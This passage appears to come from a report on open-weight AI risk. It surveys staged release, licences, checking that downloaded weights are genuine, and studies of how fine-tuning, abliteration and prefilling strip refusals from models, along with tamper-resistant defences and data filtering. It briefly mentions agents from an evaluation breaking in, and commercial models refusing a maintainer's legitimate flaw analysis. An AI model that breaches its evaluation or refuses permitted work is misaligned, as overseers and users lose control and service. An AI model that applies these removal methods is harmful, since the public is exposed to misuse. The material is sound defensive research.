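But the defenders' advantage lasts only until attackers can get something similar elsewhere. In Z.ai's figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, though well below it at building exploits. People could download GLM-5.3 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about five months in finding flaws, which is still ten times as long as Z.ai's partners had.

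An essay in Lawfare concludes from this sort of catching up that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and should concentrate on better cybersecurity. This may well be right in the long run, but it is a weak argument against delay, because improving cybersecurity takes time and restricting access is one way to gain that time.

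A better argument against vetting is that it excludes people with good reasons to use the model. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by agents from an OpenAI evaluation. Axios reports that safeguards on leading American models had first blocked the work. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. A vetting programme could have approved both, but probably not in the middle of an emergency.

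Approved users can lose access for reasons unrelated to them. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day.

### Options between hosting a model and publishing it

A developer can give users some of the benefits of open weights without publishing its strongest model straight away.

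| Option | What the developer keeps | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The weights, a view of the training data, and the power to stop a job | Privacy, freedom to choose methods, and independence from the developer |
| Weights under contract for researchers | A legal claim against known people | An application, limits on use, and often exclusion if they lack an institution |
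| A smaller or weaker public version | Custody of the strongest model | Some of the ability they wanted |
| Delayed publication | Every control until the release date | Time, in a field where models age quickly |

Hosted fine-tuning suits businesses that want a model adapted to their own documents. It is less useful to safety researchers, who often want to examine or alter the model's internals. People have used such services to remove safeguards from closed models, so the company should check the data that customers upload and test the fine-tuned model.

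Giving researchers the weights under contract solves the problem of access to the internals but creates another. Every recipient is one more place from which the weights can leak. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If twenty recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. A contract lets the developer sue whoever leaked the weights, if they can be identified, but the developer can't get the copies back. For a dangerous model, it is safer to let researchers work on machines that the developer or a government institute controls.

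Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, a day before the full GLM-5.3. Flash has 321 billion parameters and the full model has 753 billion. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (Noze, 2026) reports that by 2 September Flash had been downloaded 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. Many users seem to have been content with Flash, which suggests that withholding only the largest version would make little difference to most of them. A smaller model isn't automatically safe, however. It is cheaper to run, so more people can use whatever dangerous abilities it has, and the developer needs to test it separately.

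Delaying release hurts users more when models improve quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after publishing GLM-5.2. If it had to wait six months before publishing each model, and kept improving them at the same rate, every model would be two or three versions out of date by the time anyone could download it. That would matter to a company choosing between the open model and a hosted rival.

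### Licences and download forms

GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people do almost anything with the software. Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, while Flash kept the MIT one. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the main change, which requires a company that sells access to models to pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Everyone else can run the model, retrain it and sell the result.

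Noze adds that the clause doesn't apply to finished products with the model built in, or to services that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else.

A safety condition on hosts makes sense because a large host serves many people and can filter what they do, but this threshold covers the companies most likely to have good security already. A small host with no filters needs no review. Even the largest companies may be able to avoid review. Microsoft lists the model in its catalogue as *FW-GLM-5.3* and offers it through another company, Fireworks, and it is unclear whether Microsoft would count as merely passing on requests. Brand and Lambert also point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates".

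Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, another standard licence with few restrictions. Moonshot, however, requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a commercial agreement, a condition that looks designed mainly to protect Moonshot's income. MiniMax's licence for its M3 model lists prohibited uses. This is closer to the acceptable-use policies of hosted services, but MiniMax can't close the account of someone who ignores the list.

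To enforce such terms, a developer has to notice the breach, identify the person responsible and sue them somewhere that a court will act. Enforcement can work when the violator is a business, because it has a name, an address and money to lose, and its lawyers probably read the licence before anyone used the model. When the violator is an anonymous attacker, the developer will usually fail to notice the breach or to identify them. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter someone who is already risking prison for extortion.

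Usage terms still help a little. They tell well-meaning users where the limits are, and they give the developer grounds to ask a website to remove a copy that someone has adapted for a forbidden purpose. A developer that chooses MIT or Apache gives up those grounds, but a model released with usage restrictions no longer counts as open source. Noze thinks even Z.ai's narrow clause disqualifies GLM-5.3, because one kind of use requires Z.ai's permission.

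Developers can use a download form to make people identify themselves before they get the file. On Hugging Face, publishers can require users to log in and accept conditions, and can approve each request by hand. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on the site, uses this gating feature to reproduce Z.ai's application form for security partners. Z.ai didn't gate the public weights, according to Hugging Face's record for GLM-5.3.

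A form would have missed many users. By 2 September, compressed copies from another publisher, Unsloth, had 74,544 downloads, compared with 94,403 from Z.ai's own page, though one person may account for several downloads. Z.ai could have required Unsloth to fill in a form, but people who downloaded from Unsloth would not have seen it. Forms are most useful for contacting users about a fault, and an optional mailing list might do that nearly as well.

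### Protecting weights before release

A closed developer has to protect its weights indefinitely because it never intends to release them. A developer about to publish its weights has much less to lose from theft. Someone who stole GLM-5.3 on 14 August would have had the weights two weeks before their public release.

Those two weeks still matter if defenders are using them, and a theft would take away the developer's choice to delay further. A developer that waits for its test results before deciding whether to publish needs to protect the weights as if it might never publish them, because a thief could release them before it decides.

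After publication, protecting that particular file serves no purpose, but the company has other things to guard:

- models it hasn't released, including the next version and any larger one it has decided to keep;
- base versions, which are models before the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, if it hasn't published those too;
- copies retrained for worst-case evaluation, which may be more dangerous than anything the company plans to publish;
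- training data and training tasks, especially material it removed because it was hazardous.

The retrained copies are easy to overlook because testers make them for a single study. A developer that has trained a copy to be as good as possible at hacking should protect it at least as well as its best unreleased model, and delete it once it is no longer needed for the study.

GLM-5.3 shows why the training tasks matter as well. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from later training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-building tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within the shorter time limit and GLM-5.3 solved 105. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a thief with Z.ai's training tasks and enough computing power might have been able to build something like GLM-5.3 without stealing its weights.

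### Checking that a downloaded model is genuine

Once the weights are public, users have a different security problem. They need to know that the file they downloaded is the one the developer released, and that nobody added a backdoor on the way.

The usual way to check that downloaded weights have not been altered is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file changes the hash. The developer publishes the hash, and the user computes it again from the downloaded copy and checks that the two match. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash, so the developer should also sign the hash with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key.

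Hugging Face gives each version of a model's files a 40-character code of this kind. The one for GLM-5.3 begins aca966e4. Hugging Face's record shows that Z.ai last modified the files on 4 September, a week after the release. Z.ai may have changed only the documentation, but an organisation that has tested one version should specify its code when downloading to avoid getting a different version later.

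These checks are more likely to last than most other protections because honest users want them. But someone who wants a version without refusals will deliberately choose an altered copy and won't care whether it matches the original.

Compressed copies are harder to verify because compression changes the numbers in the file, so they can't match the original hash even if the person who made them was honest. Many users need one because they can't run the full model. By early September, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed copies of GLM-5.3, along with three fine-tuned versions. The developer could release and sign its own compressed versions in the common sizes, or whoever makes a copy could publish the exact conversion steps so that others can repeat them and compare the results.

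A matching hash also can't show that the original is safe. If Z.ai had accidentally trained a backdoor into GLM-5.3, every genuine copy would contain it and pass the check.

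## Refusal training and tamper-resistant training

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals with further training, usually cheaply. Researchers have spent several years looking for safeguards built into the weights that survive such tampering. Their methods can slow an attacker down, but none has yet held up in thorough tests without badly damaging the model.

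### How refusal training works

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The developer then trains it much more briefly on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. The developer may also train it on pairs of answers to the same request, one a refusal and one harmful, adjusting the weights to make the refusal more likely.

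Refusal training teaches a model to recognise and refuse certain kinds of request, but the knowledge needed to answer them mostly stays in the weights.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, looked for signs of this inside a small Llama model whose refusals they had partly disabled. Before the model answered, its internal activity differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests. As it answered, its activity for the harmful requests it complied with drifted towards the harmless pattern. It refused every harmful request whose activity stayed separate. They suggest that refusal depends on the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. If so, an attacker only has to disrupt that ability and doesn't need to teach the model any chemistry.

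### How people remove it

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with cooperative answers. Kuo and colleagues point out that this often removes refusals rather than adding new abilities, which explains why it takes so little data. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 examples. The resulting model scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. This was the most harmful result from 30 combinations of training settings, a search that an attacker can also run.

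Attackers can also bypass refusals without training the model further. Refusal depends largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity, which an attacker can suppress by editing the weights, a technique called abliteration. In another technique, called prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a cooperative answer and lets the model continue. This works because refusals usually come at the start of a reply.

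People can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. These figures come from the worst of 40 settings, so a typical business would probably do less damage. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records should retest the model's refusals before using it.

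Stripped copies of many models, including GLM-5.3, are already public.

### Why one upload is enough

The developer has to stop everyone who might remove the safeguard and share the result. Once one person succeeds, other users can download the stripped copy as easily as the original, no matter how hard the safeguard was to remove.

The chance that at least one stripped copy becomes public follows the same formula as the chance of a leak from researchers who receive the weights under contract, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here *n* is the number of people who could remove the safeguard, and *p* is each one's independent chance of publishing the result. These are invented figures, with *p* at 1%:

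| People able to remove the safeguard | Chance of a public stripped copy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |

A defence that cut the number of people able to remove a safeguard from 1,000 to 100 would be a technical achievement, but someone would still be more likely than not to publish a copy of the model without the safeguard. People who can't remove it themselves could then use that copy, so protecting against them would require a defence that stops nearly everyone with the skills to remove it.

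The real chances aren't independent, and *p* may be well above 1% for a popular model. People with no wish to help criminals may publish a stripped copy because refusals annoy them when they write fiction or test their own software.

A hosted model has a milder version of this problem, since people share jailbreaks online, but the company can block those.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

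One response is to make removal so difficult that almost nobody manages it. The best-known attempt is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR attacks the model repeatedly during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail:

1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, for example, training scrambles the model's internal activity on texts about the dangerous subject.
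2. The developer copies the weights and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.
3. A test on dangerous material measures how much harmful ability the attack recovered.
4. The developer changes the original weights in a direction that should make the attack less successful.
5. The same update includes a correction, based on ordinary text, that keeps the model's other abilities.
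6. The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 with attacks drawn from a varied set. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues did this 750 times.

In simplified notation, the training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*a* × E[*T*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* × *R*(*θ*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *θ* is the set of weights that the developer will publish.
- attack(*θ*) is the set of weights that a simulated attacker ends up with.
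- *T* is the tamper-resistance loss. It is low when the attacked model does badly on the dangerous material.
- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- *R* is the retention loss. It is low when the published model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before this training.
- *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, *b* was 1 and *a* was 3 or 4.

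Calculating exactly how the attacked weights depend on the original ones would take a great deal of compute. TAR instead calculates the correction that would help the attacked copy and applies it to the original as an approximation.

The choice of *T* also mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over the possible next words, than by the more obvious method of maximizing the attacker's prediction error. When they maximized the error, it shot up for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again as the attacker recovered. With the uncertainty reward, training eventually thwarted the simulated attacker throughout the 64-step run. To protect refusals, they used a version of *T* that rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

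"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25% on the dangerous subjects.

| Subject | Dangerous questions, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | Ordinary questions, without and with TAR |
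|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2, 60.7 |

With the best competing defence in biology, the average attack brought the score back to 61.3%, so TAR seemed like a big improvement. It was also clear from the start that TAR lowered scores on ordinary questions by an average of 10.6 points. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, the attack success rate averaged between 61% and 64%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

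### Other ways to resist retraining

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning. Some, including TAR, aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The others let it learn but try to ruin its general ability in the process, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful material towards random noise, to leave an attacker little to rebuild from. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to keep refusing anyway, in the hope that it will also keep refusing after an attacker changes the weights. VAA is similar but disturbs the weights instead.

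SEAM, one of the self-destructing methods, trains the model so that the weight changes that would improve its harmful answers are as close as possible to the opposite of those that would improve its ordinary answers. An attacker who changes the weights to get better harmful answers should then make the ordinary ones worse. SDD tries to get the same effect by teaching the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text.

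Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, take a more mathematical approach. Training works by moving the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, the steps have to be small or training becomes unstable. In an idealised case, the number of steps that the best standard method needs is about

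√(2*L* × *d*² / *ε*) − 1

where *L* measures the curvature, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, and *ε* is the error the attacker will accept. Making the curvature 100 times larger therefore makes training take about ten times as many steps.

SpecDef greatly increases the curvature by enlarging some components of the weights and adding layers that cancel the effect on the output. With a strong enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model instead of restoring the harmful ability. Altering ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds, and a Llama model's scores on ordinary tests changed by no more than about one point.

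SpecDef has two serious drawbacks. It slows all fine-tuning, so a hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as an attacker, which undermines one of the main reasons to publish weights. Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training by making the model larger. If the developer squares the strength of the defence, the attacker need only add about twice as many layers. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so a stronger version of SpecDef wouldn't solve the problem.

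### Why the early results were fragile

Within months of TAR's publication, other researchers found that its results depended heavily on details of the tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and RepNoise on the models released by each method's developers. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which the developers claimed both methods could resist, and often reran the original attacks almost unchanged.

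RepNoise's original tests used the training examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs sometimes left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack. They also ran three attacks from TAR's original tests five times each. The most successful run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so the original measurements weren't wrong, but an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

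TAR's protection seemed to come largely from making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. Attacks that avoided the instability recovered most of the knowledge every time.

The retests also suggested that neither method had removed the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. The TAR model recovered much of its dangerous biology knowledge after training on ordinary biology texts that it was supposed to remember. Even without further training, putting the test questions in the model's normal chat format raised the score of an early TAR version from about 25% to more than 45%. A later version fixed this but became overcautious about harmless biology questions.

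Qi and colleagues also objected that TAR's main results averaged over all the attacks. Most of the attacks were variations on the same fine-tuning method, and TAR resisted many of these well. But its developers had already found that one common, cheaper kind of fine-tuning largely broke it. An attacker would use that kind, so the worst result is a much better measure of the danger than the average.

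### What the 2026 tests found

Researchers have since tested more defences, with better methods, and the results have been mostly bad for the defences.

#### TamperBench

TamperBench is a standard set of tests for comparing models and defences. Hossain and colleagues used it to try nine attacks on 21 open-weight models: six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth.

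This limit matters because an attacker wants a model that still works. Without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that degraded may agree to help with anything, but its help is unlikely to be useful.

Even with the limit, every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Of these, TAR had the lowest worst-case score, at 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. However, TAR had reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would publish a model with that much damage, especially if they are competing for users.

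Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably resisted the attacks. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, severely impaired the Llama models, which were still harmful after tampering.

Most of this work used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. Larger models probably aren't much harder to tamper with, though, since a smaller experiment found that models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as those with 8 billion.

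#### Continued training

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker continues fine-tuning for longer. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models.

All 72 models ended more harmful than they started, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT. After three passes through the data on Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

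VAA was the exception on one model, Zephyr, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's score on ordinary tests from 0.664 to 0.425, and on Qwen3 it neither kept harmfulness low nor preserved the model's ability. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so another run might have broken the defence on Zephyr.

Self-destructing defences also performed poorly. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse when someone trains it on harmful data. At the highest training speed, Zephyr's harmfulness under CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its ordinary ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so an attacker would still have a fairly useful model.

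#### Attacks that need no training

A defence that resists fine-tuning can still fail against a simpler attack. Kuo and colleagues tested the defences TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefilling. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SEAM, abliteration raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% to 73% on one set of requests and from 0% to 96% on another. Prefilling alone had a much smaller effect.

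These figures count a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which overstates the attack's effectiveness. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the full success rate. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because someone running the model can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

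It is hard to tell how well TAR withstands abliteration. In the main experiment by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration raised the attack success rate against TAR only from 5% to 26% on the first set of requests. In their later comparison of several defences, the rate was 83% for the same base model and requests. Differences in set-up may explain the gap, but the lower figure is not reassuring.

They then developed a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant training (ART), which simulates the edit during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall protection in that comparison:

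| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success after fine-tuning | Success after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

The combination lowers both numbers, but an attacker still gets answers to two-thirds of harmful requests without training the model.

#### The best surviving defence

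No defence did best in all these tests. TAR had the best worst-case result of the published defences in TamperBench, VAA had the most striking result under continued training, and TAR with ART did best against fine-tuning combined with abliteration. Each result applies to particular models, and both TAR and VAA badly damaged ordinary ability.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, try to put safety and ability into one number. At regular points during an attack they calculate

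safety × ability

where safety is the share of dangerous biology questions the model gets wrong and ability is its average score on ordinary tests. They then add up the results over the whole attack. Multiplying means that a model can't get a good score by being safe but useless.

TAR came last of eleven models on this measure. Its safety stayed high throughout, but it had so little ability left that the product of the two was tiny. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence against tampering, scored highest. Latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to mean much.

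### Does raising the cost still help?

A safeguard that skilled attackers can defeat may still prevent much of the misuse that others would attempt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly argues that anti-tampering methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

The argument works best for accidental damage to safeguards. A company fine-tuning a model for ordinary work isn't trying to get around them and won't download a copy without them. Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of case with a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it reduced the post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Protection against accidental damage still seems achievable, and it would help many people.

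The case for tamper-resistant training is much less convincing for deliberate misuse. Current defences make the attack longer, but it is very short to begin with. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, an undefended Llama 3.1 8B needed 10 steps of fine-tuning to pass 60% on dangerous biology questions. At the settings that suited the attacker best, it needed 30 steps with RepNoise and 66 with TAR. That is more than six times as many steps with TAR, but someone able to run 10 steps can almost certainly run 66. At a setting that suited the attacker badly, the model with TAR did not pass 60% in any of the test's 510 steps, so a defence can look strong if its developer tries too few settings.

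Making safeguards moderately harder to remove should deter low-skill users, but these users are also the most likely to download a copy with the safeguards already removed. The burglar comparison fails here because opening one lock doesn't open every other house, while one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the copy with everyone else.

Some deterrence remains because a person looking for a stripped copy may not trust a file from a stranger, and websites can remove the copies they find. If a defence delayed the first public copy by several months, defenders could use the time much as they use the early stages of a staged release, but nobody has shown a delay that long. For a small model, even the 3,375 steps in the longest of these tests would probably take hours or days.

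A weak defence could also do harm by making a developer overconfident. A company that wrongly believes its model's refusals will survive might publish a model it would otherwise have held back. It can avoid this mistake by running its worst-case evaluation on the defended weights and crediting the defence only with the difference it makes to the result.

### What a credible claim would report

Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance to the security ratings of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common tools. The buyer knows what kind of attack the safe can resist, though someone may still be able to open it. Developers could describe the tamper resistance of their models in the same way.

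To do that, a developer would need to report:

- **The attacker's budget.** This includes the number of examples and steps, the computing power, and how many settings the testers tried. They should also continue the attack until more training stops making the model more harmful. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from earlier security research that few realistic attackers can afford 100 attempts but not 1,000.
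- **The worst result.** The developer should repeat each attack with different random choices and report the most successful run as well as the average.
- **Ordinary ability.** Readers need to know how much the defence costs honest users before any attack, and whether a successful attacker ends up with a working model.
- **An undefended copy under the same attack.** Without this comparison, a low score might only mean that the attack was weak.
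- **Attacks that need no training.** A safeguard that fails when someone edits the weights or starts the answer isn't tamper-resistant in any useful sense, however well it survives fine-tuning.
- **Training on harmless data.** If this brings the dangerous knowledge back, the defence had only hidden it.

Outside testers should then try attacks that the developer didn't plan for. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other teams' tests found that the best defences resisted several hundred.

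An honest claim might look like this, with invented numbers:

> We tried 40 training settings, five times each, with up to 10,000 harmful examples. At worst, this training raised the defended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.30, while the same attacks raised an undefended copy's score to 0.85. Editing the weights without training raised the defended model's score to 0.40. The defence lowered ordinary test scores by 2%.

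Open-weight developers have published very little of this kind. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues noted that Meta generally gave no figures even for the dangerous abilities of its Llama models.

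## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can recover it by fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. A developer can instead keep the relevant material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker would have to teach it first. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, explains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

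Filtering training data has withstood hostile fine-tuning better than the safeguards developers add afterwards. But it works much better against some dangers than others, and it does little against an attacker who can give the model the missing information.

### How data filtering works

A language model's pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, describe a pipeline for removing sensitive biology:

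1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in, which was the case for about 92%.
3. A classifier, which is a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and scores how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. The developer removes those above a chosen score.
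4. The developer makes up the lost text with other documents or by repeating some of what is left.
5. The developer trains the model from scratch on the result.
6. Testers measure what the model knows about the unwanted subject and about everything else, then try to restore the missing knowledge and measure again.

The keyword search takes very little computing, and the classifier used about 0.83% as much as training the model did. Correcting a mistake can take much more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

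A developer can also skip the classifier and remove every document the keyword search catches. This misses fewer dangerous documents, but it also removes many harmless ones, such as an article on food hygiene that uses two of the listed terms.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one on the unfiltered data. For another, they filtered the data with the keyword search alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. A third model had the same main-stage data as the second, but in the final stage the classifier cleared some of the documents that the keyword search had flagged, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed.

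To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others.

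On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still got some answers right, either from remaining knowledge or by guessing. The researchers found no loss of ability on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards a developer can add after training. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text while trying to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

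| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, no attack | Lowers the score | Lowers it slightly more |
| Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text | No knowledge returns | Quickly stops working |
| Fine-tuning on sensitive biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| The answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

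The hostile fine-tuning made two passes through the sensitive biology documents, totaling 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. The result for harmless fine-tuning may matter just as much in practice, because a business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents won't accidentally bring the dangerous knowledge back.

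Combining the two methods gave the best results overall. Teaching the model false biology did not work. The researchers had a language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and added these versions to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### What it costs to reverse

Ten thousand steps is a big improvement on the few hundred that earlier safeguards could withstand, but it doesn't take much computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50, and that an attacker who already had a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

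The dataset could be the expensive part of teaching a model to help with a real weapon, because experts would have to find and check the material. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents, which are only a harmless stand-in for such material, cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle is plausible, but nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

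As with refusals, one person could restore the knowledge and upload the model for everyone. But far fewer people have a reason to, since hardly anyone needs a chatbot to know more about enhancing pathogens. Those who do are mostly scientists, who have some reason to be careful with the restored model. So a public copy may take longer to appear, even if the knowledge is easy to restore.

The developer is unusually well placed to test this defence because it has the documents it removed. It can fine-tune a copy of the model on them and measure how much ability comes back. OpenAI did not run this test for gpt-oss.

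### When the user supplies the information

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them if they are in the prompt. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

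An attacker gains little by pasting one abstract into a model's prompt, since someone who has already found the right paper can read it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use without a model. This argument weakens as models do more of the work themselves. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a long task, can run hundreds of searches, read the results and combine them into a plan without the attacker having to know which paper matters. The same work would take a novice months.

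Even with a browser, a model trained on filtered data might be held back by what it doesn't know. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the same could be true of models, but notes that nobody had directly tested this in large ones. It would be valuable to test it by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same browser and the same long biology task, and comparing how far they get.

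Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied abstract, but failed when the researchers also fine-tuned them. Someone running the weights can fine-tune the model and also controls its browser, so the developer of an open model has no reliable defence against this combination.

The same weakness helps legitimate users. A vaccine researcher can give a filtered model the relevant papers and get useful work out of it without anyone retraining the model or approving the request.

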